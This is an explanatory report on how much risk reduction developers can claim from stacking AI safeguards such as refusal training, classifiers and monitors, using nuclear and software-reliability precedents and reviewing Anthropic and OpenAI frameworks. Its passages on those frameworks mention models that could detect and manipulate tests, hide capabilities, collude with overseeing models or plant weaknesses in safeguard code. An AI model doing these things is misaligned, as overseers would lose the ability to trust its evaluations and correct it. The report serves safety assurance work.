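# Crediting independence between safeguard layers in frontier AI safety cases and frameworks

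## Safeguard layers, safety cases and the meaning of credit

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, seldom rely on a single protection against serious misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen the text it receives and produces, watch for suspicious accounts, and keep some systems off the internet. A safeguard layer is one such measure that could stop a harmful outcome by itself. A safeguard stack is all the layers that protect one deployment or training environment. The usual argument for a stack is that one layer will catch what another misses.

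How much safer a developer can claim to be with four layers than with one depends on whether the layers miss the same harmful cases. Suppose each layer misses one in ten of the harmful cases it should stop. If the misses are independent, about one case in 10,000 gets past all four layers. If all four layers miss the same cases, one in ten still gets through, and the last three layers add nothing. Testing each layer separately would give the same four miss rates in both situations. Telling them apart requires comparing which cases each layer missed, or running an assembled test, meaning a test of the whole stack as deployed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) fairly complains that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

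### The usual layers

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Classifiers are separate from the model. An input classifier screens the user's prompt before the model answers it, and an output classifier screens the answer before it reaches the user.

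Monitoring covers a longer stretch of activity, such as a user's requests over a week or the successive steps of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), and can detect patterns that no single message would show. Account controls limit who can use the model, through identity checks, restricted access to sensitive capabilities, and bans for abusive users. Network isolation matters most when the model itself might cause harm, such as during training or testing, because a model with no connection to outside systems cannot attack them. In human review, a person looks at flagged cases and decides what to do.

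Real stacks combine a few of these. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement for agents: pattern-matching rules, one or more language models that judge each proposed action, and sometimes a human reviewer.

However, a developer can count two safeguards as layers against the same harm only if both had a chance to stop it. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating agent safeguards as complementary, each addressing a different failure. That is sensible advice about coverage, but safeguards that address different failures don't back each other up. A filter for stolen passwords and a filter for questions about making pathogens protect against more together than either does alone, but neither catches what the other misses. Likewise, banning an account after a successful attack may prevent the next attack but does nothing to stop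 the first.

### Frameworks, safety cases and credit

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and it applies to all the developer's frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two in this way and divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition, which draws on a Ministry of Defence standard, and applies it to training as well as deployment.

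A framework can require several safeguards, but a safety case has to show what they achieve. Buhl and colleagues point out that the case must show not only that the developer followed its own framework but also why following it keeps risk acceptable. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody can confirm a probability this low just by observing how often such events occur. A developer relying on safeguards to meet the objective would have to derive the figure from larger probabilities that tests can measure, and the obvious way is to measure each layer and combine the results.

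Credit is the reduction in estimated risk that a reviewer allows a developer to claim for a layer. Suppose one layer misses 1% of harmful cases, and the developer adds a second that misses 10% when tested alone. The developer wants credit for a tenfold reduction, which would bring the joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that every layer misses) down to 0.1%. The reviewer may grant credit for the full tenfold reduction, for only a twofold reduction, or for none.

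The term "credit" is standard in nuclear safety, where reviewers routinely allow less of it than the applicant wants. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that software for detecting hardware faults can earn only limited credit in a reliability calculation, and that they should reject any claim that it detects 100% of faults. ONR objects that nobody can have high confidence in such a claim for a complex system, even if the software is very good. Credit therefore depends on the evidence for a layer as well as on its quality.

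### The multiplication rule

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes it as a set of concentric barriers, all of which must fail before anyone is harmed. The three classic barriers in a reactor are the fuel cladding, the pressure vessel and the containment building. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both invoke the idea for AI.

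If safeguard layers fail independently, the joint miss rate of the stack is the product of the layers' miss rates. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single technique, if their failures were perfectly correlated.

The rule holds only if the layers are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one layer does not change the chance that another misses the same case. The second layer matters only for cases the first has missed, so the second number in the multiplication should be the second layer's miss rate on those cases. Testing the second layer alone gives its miss rate on all cases. The two rates are equal if the layers are independent, but otherwise the cases the first layer missed may well be harder than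 average.

Yang's measurements show that multiplying two safeguards' miss rates can predict their joint miss rate well for one pair and badly for another. The data cover 560 agent actions that the safeguards should have blocked, counting an escalation to a human as a catch. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying these gives an expected joint miss rate of about 1.4%, and the observed rate was 1.3%, or seven actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected rate was 1.1%, but the observed rate was 5.2%, or 29 actions. Each judge missed about half of the actions that the other had missed. A reviewer who gave full credit for the second judge would have underestimated the joint miss rate nearly fivefold.

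These figures come from a fixed set of written test cases. The tests include no adaptive attacker, who would study the safeguards and change approach to defeat them, and Yang warns against reading even the good result as protection from one. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and can design the same text to fool the judge.

Extra layers also have a drawback that the rule leaves out. Any single layer can stop an action, whether harmful or harmless, so false alarms tend to accumulate as layers are added. A layer that receives little credit may still block a good deal of legitimate work.

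### Redundancy, diversity and three kinds of independence

Redundancy here means adding identical components, such as a second pump or a second copy of a classifier. Regulators sometimes use the word more broadly. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) defines it to include both identical and diverse alternatives. Diversity is a difference in design, signal, technology or people, intended to make layers fail on different cases. A rule that matches text patterns and a model that judges meaning are diverse. Independence is the result designers hope to get from diversity, but nobody can tell from the design whether they have achieved it.

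Redundancy helps a great deal against random breakdowns. Two pumps, for example, seldom wear out in the same hour. Redundancy helps much less with software. ONR explains to its inspectors that software fails when a particular input triggers a fault already in it, rather than by wearing out. Two copies of a program that receive the same input will therefore hit the same fault, as will two copies of a classifier given the same prompt.

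This is an example of common-cause failure, the failure of several layers from one shared cause. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, adds in its definition that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The shared cause can be a copied program, but the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) also lists identical requirements or designs and unidentified dependencies. Such dependencies are a particular concern where systems are interconnected or share resources such as networks and power supplies.

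Calling two safeguards independent can mean three things. Statistical independence means knowing that one layer missed a case doesn't change the probability that the other misses it. The multiplication rule requires this kind. Architectural independence means the layers share no component, such as a model, a server or a data feed. Organisational independence means different people or companies built or checked them. A developer can establish architectural independence from system diagrams and organisational independence from contracts and staff lists. Showing statistical independence requires evidence about which cases the layers miss.

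Architectural and organisational independence do not prove statistical independence. Three of Yang's four judges came from one vendor and the fourth from another, so three of the six possible pairs combined separate models from separate companies. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs.

Why the judges failed together is less clear. Part of the reason is surely that some cases are hard for any judge, which can make even independently developed components fail together. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the correlation, depending on the measure, and does not treat the remainder as proof of a shared mechanism. The cause matters less to a reviewer, because multiplying the judges' separate miss rates underestimates how often they fail together, whether they share a flaw or just find the same cases hard.

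Software engineers once hoped that separate programming teams would make different mistakes. Preckshot cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as evidence that teams working from the same requirements too often make similar ones, although he calls the data very sparse. Programs written by AI models show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. The study, a preprint awaiting peer review, also found that diversity helps, but a reviewer cannot infer the size of the benefit from the fact that there are two makers.

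Products from different suppliers can contain the same parts. Preckshot notes that many computer designs use the same chips, and that in extreme cases two suppliers have bought the same circuit board from one manufacturer and sold it under their own labels.

### Why nuclear protection is the comparison

Many industries use backup systems, but nuclear regulation is the useful comparison because its regulators had to decide whether to credit a second computer-based protection system that might contain the same software fault as the first.

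According to Preckshot, engineers working with older analog protection systems could usually assume that any common-cause failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or premature wear. That assumption doesn't hold for software, because every copy of a program can contain the same fault from the day of installation, and the fault can stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. The NRC accepts that, except for simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital control system or know all the ways it might fail. Much the same limits on testing and predicting failures apply to large AI models.

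The UK faced the question at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. A minister's written answer from 1991, in the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* record, describes a primary protection system based on computers and a secondary one that was not. Together, they had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, or occasions when the reactor needs them to act. ONR gives the typical split as one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying these rates gives the required figure, so the designers relied on the same multiplication rule that AI developers use when they combine layers. According to ONR, the justification was the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

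If both systems had been complex computers, the multiplication would have been much harder to defend. According to ONR, whether anyone can show that two such systems are independent enough to multiply their reliability figures "remains an open question despite significant research". Where a single computer-based system cannot give enough protection, ONR normally expects a simple hardware backup, although it will consider two diverse computer-based systems case by case.

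American reviewers examine a design in blocks, which are parts of the system they assume fail as a unit, and ask what protection remains when blocks fail together. Any resulting credit can be narrow. For example, Preckshot describes equipment outside the main safety systems that may earn credit only for compensating for rare common-cause failures of the main protection.

The comparison has a large gap because adaptive attackers, unlike reactor faults, study the safeguards and search for an input that defeats every layer. Even without such attackers, nuclear regulators did not accept that building the two halves of a protection system separately was sufficient grounds for multiplying their failure probabilities.

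## How correlated failure changes the value of a second layer

Correlation measures how much two layers miss the same cases. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases. A reviewer who knows the correlation and each layer's miss rate can calculate the joint miss rate, and from that how much credit to give the second layer.

### The formula for two layers

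Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two layers, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses. Then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to layered defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects it for correlation. The formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is the joint rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the square root shown here.

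If each layer misses 10% of harmful cases and the layers are independent, both will miss 1% of cases. The square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.6%.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on cases the first missed | Reduction in misses from the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | tenfold |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% | about twofold |
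| 1 | 10% | 100% | none |

A correlation of 0.4 removes most of the credit the developer hoped for. That level is realistic, since the median correlation between Yang's pairs of language-model judges was 0.43 when an escalation to a human counted as a miss.

Correlation reduces the value of a second layer most when both layers rarely miss. If both have miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second layer misses a share p + ρ(1−p) of the cases that got past the first. That share can't fall below ρ, however small p is. With a correlation of 0.1, the second layer can therefore reduce misses at most tenfold. Two layers that each miss one case in 1,000 would then together miss about one in 10,000, whereas multiplying their miss rates, which assumes independence, gives one in a million.

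Even smaller correlations matter at these miss rates, and they are hard to detect. With a correlation of 0.01, the same two layers would jointly miss about 11 cases in a million instead of one. A test with 10,000 cases would probably find no joint misses either way. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

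The correlation can also mislead when the layers have different miss rates, because it can't reach 1 unless both miss the same number of cases. For example, if one layer misses 1% of cases, another misses 10%, and the second misses every case the first does, then the second adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.30. Yang therefore also reports each correlation as a share of the highest value the two miss rates allow.

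Finally, the formula applies only when both layers evaluate the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed layers run one after another, and that a layer that alters the prompt changes the next layer's input. A tester also can't measure the correlation by attacking each layer separately with prompts tailored to it, because the two layers then receive different inputs.

### Why separately built layers fail together

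Separately built layers can still fail together, because some cases are hard for any layer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed how to calculate this effect for N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to one specification and the system uses the majority answer.

They consider all the programs people might write for a job and define the share that would fail on a given input, which later authors call the input's difficulty. For an AI safeguard, if many teams each trained a classifier to the same brief, the difficulty of a prompt would be the share of those classifiers that missed it.

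Now pick two of the classifiers at random. On a prompt with difficulty 0.3, each has a 0.3 chance of a miss, and the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. On any single prompt, then, the two are independent. Over a mixture of prompts they aren't, because the average of the squared difficulties is larger than the square of the average difficulty. The gap between them is the variance, the standard measure of how much difficulty varies from case to case:

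joint miss rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, with a 0.02 chance that each layer misses them, and 10% are hard, with a 0.82 chance. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, or 10% of cases, as before. The chance that both miss is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676, or about 6.8%. Multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates gives only 1%, and the other 5.8 percentage points come from the variance in miss chance across cases. The correlation between the layers' misses is 0.64, and adding the second layer cuts misses by only about a third.

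This happens because a case the first layer misses is more likely to be hard. Hard cases make up 10% of all cases but 82% of those the first layer misses, so the second layer misses 68% of the cases that reach it.

Adding more layers of the same kind reduces the joint miss rate slowly. In this example, ten layers would still jointly miss 1.4% of cases, or about one in 70, compared with one in ten billion if the layers were independent.

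Components that rarely fail have the same problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an artificial example in which 99% of demands cause no failures. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, and two such programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that, on average over the programs teams might write, failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. They thought this unlikely in most applications. They calculated that a majority vote among five programs would cut failures by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but by about two if difficulty varied. With varying difficulty, it would take 17 programs, rather than five, to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. They had no data on difficulty,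 so they picked a distribution that seemed reasonable, and the figures only illustrate how large the effect can be.

Their warning that adding programs to a voting system can make it less reliable doesn't apply to safeguard stacks in which any layer can block a harmful case. Voting can fail this way because on some inputs most of the programs may be wrong and outvote the rest. In such a stack, another layer can't increase the number of misses, provided it doesn't interfere with the others.

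The model describes an average over everything that teams might have built, so a particular pair of layers may do better or worse than that average. Estimating the difficulties is usually impossible, since it would require many independently built versions of the same thing. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't infer the reliability of a pair from the reliability of its parts and must measure the pair itself. By their calculation, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and each further tenfold improvement requires ten times as many.

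The result also depends on which cases arrive. An attacker who has learned what the hard cases look like will send only those. In the example above, each layer would then miss 82% of the attacks and the pair would miss 67%. Protection is poor even though the layers' misses are independent within that group and the multiplication rule holds exactly.

### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw on the same pool of possible designs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when the teams have to use different methods. If one layer is a classifier and the other is a set of text-matching rules, a prompt may be hard for one and easy for the other. Every case then has two difficulties, one for method A and one for method B, and averaging over cases gives:

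joint miss rate = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the joint miss rate is then lower than under independence.

As in the earlier example, each method misses 2% of its easy cases and 82% of its hard ones. For each method 10% of cases are hard, but which cases those are may now differ between methods.

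| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | Reduction in misses from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 1.5-fold |
| Half | 3.6% | 2.8-fold |
| One in ten | 1% | tenfold |
| None | 0.36% | 28-fold |

If the two layers have no failures in common, the second does nearly three times better than it would if they failed independently. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that hardware can also, in theory, do better than independence.

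However, this condition is demanding. One in ten is the overlap that chance alone would produce if the two methods' weak spots were unrelated. To get a lower overlap, a developer needs each method to be stronger than usual where the other is weak. A prompt that hides its purpose well is likely to be hard for most methods, so overlap seems the safer assumption until someone has checked. Littlewood and Miller show that different design decisions are likely to produce different behaviour, but a reviewer can't infer from this how different the behaviour of two particular layers will be.

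Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth having. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340 families, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

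### The beta factor

Models based on difficulty need information engineers seldom have. Yang describes the beta factor as the standard treatment of common-cause failure. It is the probability that, when one component fails, the others fail from the same cause.

In the model's simplest form, a fraction β (beta) of each layer's misses comes from shared causes that defeat both layers at once, and the remaining misses are independent. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is approximately βp + ((1−β)p)². If each layer misses 10% of cases and β is 0.1, this is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%, so the second layer reduces misses by a factor of about 5.5.

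The model assumes that the layers are alike, that a shared cause always defeats all of them, and that all other failures are independent. These assumptions fit a server outage that disables two classifiers together better than a difficult prompt, which one classifier may catch and another miss. The model also can't represent layers that miss the same attack less often than independent layers would. Because a shared cause defeats every layer in the model, adding more layers can't bring the joint miss rate below βp, which is 1% in this example.

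The estimated joint miss rate depends heavily on β, which the model provides no way to calculate. For two layers that each miss one case in 1,000, a developer could lower the estimate about ninefold just by choosing a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Some work on AI safeguards assumes a value for the correlation between layers' failures without measuring it. Alotaibi and Ahmed criticise several earlier papers for assuming independence, which means a correlation of zero. They say these papers infer independence from the fact that the safeguards work in different ways, without checking whether they miss different inputs. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) allows for some correlation. It proposes seven layers for protecting government chatbots and claims that they can make attacks 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed than a single layer would, "even accounting for correlated failures". This claim comes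 from a theoretical analysis that bounds the correlation by how much the layers' features overlap. The paper's simulation covers only four of the seven layers, so it can't show how often all seven would fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is the 1986 experiment that Preckshot cites, which Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities, on opposite sides of the country, to write the same program separately. The program, a simple part of an anti-missile system, read radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor.

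All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each got a different set because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

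The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that the paper's test statistic implies for independent programs. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence by a wide margin at the 99% confidence level.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Other programmers forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. The correlation between these failures is only about 0.4, but the first program could not have caught any of the second's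 37 failures. The shared faults analysed at the time all involved programs from both universities, so distance and separate teaching had not prevented them.

The experiment started a long argument. Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that students had written small programs using a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. He and a colleague also cited a later UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

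Knight and Leveson replied that finding few identical faults proves little, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. They also thought its specification was so detailed that it left little room for the programs to differ. Their strongest reply was an experiment by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Like Knight and Leveson, the group rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

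Some criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment is valid. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that the result might not extend to other applications. Better development might well reduce the correlation, but a reviewer would have to measure how often the programs fail together to learn by how much. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that researchers are again running experiments with many versions because AI has made programs cheap to write.

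### What a correlated layer still adds

Knight and Leveson's 1986 data show a large benefit from diverse software, though people often cite the result as a reason not to use it. A single program failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the multiplication rule would give a failure rate of roughly 0.0001% for the vote, several hundred times lower than for a single program.

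The benefit was an average, though. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a reviewer can't assume that the system under review achieves the average gain. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone.

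Alotaibi and Ahmed draw the same conclusion from the formula for two layers. Positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer, but the layer still reduces misses unless it fails on every harmful case that the first misses. When two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and the correlation is 0.4, the second stops 54 of every 100 that get past the first, compared with 90 if the layers were independent.

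## What developers' frameworks and current law say about layered safeguards

A reviewer deciding how much credit to give a second layer needs to know how often it misses the cases that got past the first. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on several safeguards, but neither commits in its current framework to collecting that evidence. Neither company claims that its safeguards fail independently or specifies how to combine results for separate safeguards into an estimate for all of them together.

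Four documents set out Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover catastrophic risks from each company's models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains the most specific rule about layers in any of the four.

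| Document | Does it invoke defence in depth? | Does it claim independence? | What must the safeguards achieve? | What evidence does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (Anthropic) | Not by name; "some combination" of measures against misaligned AI | No | "A strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the industry) | Regular Risk Reports that discuss how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains |
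| Preparedness Framework, version 2 (OpenAI) | Yes, for security: "multiple defensive barriers" | No | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, and an assessment of residual risk |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | "Layered controls" for security | No | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" | A written justification, including conditions under which it may stop holding |
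| August 2026 rules for research environments (OpenAI) | Yes: "defense in depth" | No, but one compromise must not "by itself" open the internet or other internal networks | Strictest security for the Astra model and cyber workloads | Red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) and continuous automated tests |

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each capability level required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models. It instead recommends that, at each capability threshold, a frontier developer make "a strong argument" that a particular catastrophic outcome won't happen or won't become significantly more likely.

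This approach suits layered safeguards because a developer can hardly make a strong argument about the outcome without considering how often all its layers miss the same case. However, Anthropic doesn't define "strong", and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

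For now, the standard is mostly a recommendation. Anthropic separates its plans as a company from its recommendations for the industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make commitments in limited circumstances. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk.

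The policy doesn't always call for more than one layer. Where a model could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects a developer to need restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations. The developer should also make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get round these measures. One very good safeguard could satisfy that wording. A developer would also need precautions against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but those block a different route to harm.

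The phrase "some combination" appears where Anthropic discusses misaligned AI, meaning systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects a developer to combine several of these:

- internal compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review;
- capability assessments showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage;
- monitoring or restricting how the model behaves and how staff use it;
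- evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

Of these four, only code review and monitoring are layers in the sense used so far, because they can stop an act of sabotage. Capability assessments and evidence about the model's tendencies are reasons to think it could not or would not attempt one. A reviewer therefore can't give each of the four its own miss rate and multiply them, especially as both kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognised its tests could hide both an ability and a bad tendency. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating testing, though it doesn't discuss what this means for combining the evidence.

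Anthropic's policy describes two cases in which a single cause could defeat several protections, but it doesn't address how often layers fail together. The first case is AI systems that do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at manipulating evidence. At that point, Anthropic asks for "very high evidentiary standards", including careful analysis of whether much of the key evidence is suspect. The second is malicious insiders, including the chief executive, who might use their access to get around the company's rules. Both are good examples of common-cause failure that a reviewer could start from, but Anthropic doesn't extend the reasoning to a jailbreak that refusals, classifiers and monitoring all miss.

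The policy also doesn't guarantee that an outsider will raise the matter. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that works alongside the board, can also request a review. External reviewers assess the quality of the reasoning, so they could object to an argument that ignores shared failures. The separate, roughly annual compliance review wouldn't catch this because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

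Anthropic's own plan for known chemical and biological weapons is more concrete. The company promises to maintain or improve a set of protections that includes classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and access controls for trusted users. Trusted users can receive exemptions from the classifiers, which is reasonable for, say, a vaccine researcher, but makes the classifiers' protection depend on the vetting. An impostor who passes the vetting may not face the classifiers at all, so a reviewer should not multiply the miss rates of the two safeguards for that route.

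Anthropic described a complete stack more openly in October 2024, in non-binding plans for these protections. It called them a "defense-in-depth strategy with four main layers", each meant to catch misuse that earlier ones missed. The layers were access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring classifiers that examine the model's answers more closely, and a process for detecting and fixing new jailbreaks.

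The plans describe several links between these layers. They named two sources for detecting new jailbreaks, the slower classifiers and reports from the bug-bounty programme. If those classifiers missed a jailbreak and no bounty hunter reported it, the fourth layer might never start. Anthropic also planned to update the real-time classifiers with data from the slower monitoring. That should improve them, but attacks missing from the monitoring data would also be missing from that part of their training. Four layers may still be much better than one, but the plans don't give grounds for treating them as four independent chances to stop an attack.

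### OpenAI's separate tests for separate safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about testing, but the tests apply to individual safeguards. OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then chooses safeguards for each of these. For every safeguard, it identifies a way to measure effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark.

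When each safeguard passes its own test, the results guarantee only that the stack catches at least as much as its best safeguard does alone. Suppose three safeguards must catch 90%, 95% and 99% of the same representative set of harmful cases, and all three just pass, missing 10%, 5% and 1%. If the misses are independent, 0.005% of the cases get past all three. But if the best safeguard misses only cases that the other two also miss, 1% get through, which is 200 times as many. OpenAI gives its reviewers no rule for choosing between these figures.

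The framework has a natural place for such a rule. Before deployment, staff compile a Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with its safeguards, details their effectiveness, assesses the residual risk and notes important limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Assessing residual risk from several layers requires some assumption about how their failures overlap, but OpenAI doesn't make staff state or defend that assumption in the report.

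Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows a developer to rely on one safeguard if it is good enough. To guard against malicious users, the company must address every plausible known route to severe harm with "one or more" of three claims: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. Adding a second claim strengthens the argument only if that claim holds in cases where the first fails.

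OpenAI's monitoring claim covers what happens "if a model does not refuse and provides assistance to harmful tasks", so it concerns the monitor's miss rate on cases that refusal training has already missed, which is the rate a reviewer needs. But the suggested evidence doesn't match the claim. OpenAI proposes red-teaming "each oversight and review mechanism" and measuring how well it detects harmful activity. A monitor could do well on a general set of harmful requests and badly on the disguised ones that got past the model's refusals. To support the claim as worded, testers would have to collect those disguised requests and run the monitor on them.

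Two other items on OpenAI's list, the results of public jailbreak bounties and the record of jailbreaks found in past deployments, might show how the layers work together, depending on which layers were switched on at the time. However, OpenAI calls all these tests illustrative and doesn't commit to testing the deployed layers together.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the practice of rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed" and prefers a fuller assessment of each safeguard. The criticism seems fair, because a capability test is a poor substitute for an attacker who is trying to defeat the safeguards. But assessing each safeguard more thoroughly doesn't show what the protected model would still do, which the old method was meant to measure.

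OpenAI recognises that one failure could disable several protections. In its framework's section on cybersecurity, it warns that a model able to bypass monitoring or sandboxing (the isolated environments in which models run code) could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Its research category "Undermining Safeguards" includes a model that colludes with the models overseeing it or plants weaknesses in safeguard code. If OpenAI finds that ability or tendency in a highly capable model, its case for the safeguards must be robust to it. This is the nearest thing to a rule on common-cause failure in the framework, but it applies only to causes that originate in the model and that OpenAI has discovered, so it doesn't cover two classifiers with the same blind spot.

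OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "defense in depth" only under security controls, where it lists protections such as physical security, network separation and encryption and describes them as "overlapping and complementary". Only overlapping controls back each other up, so a reviewer would have to identify which controls guard against the same attack before crediting any of them as a second layer.

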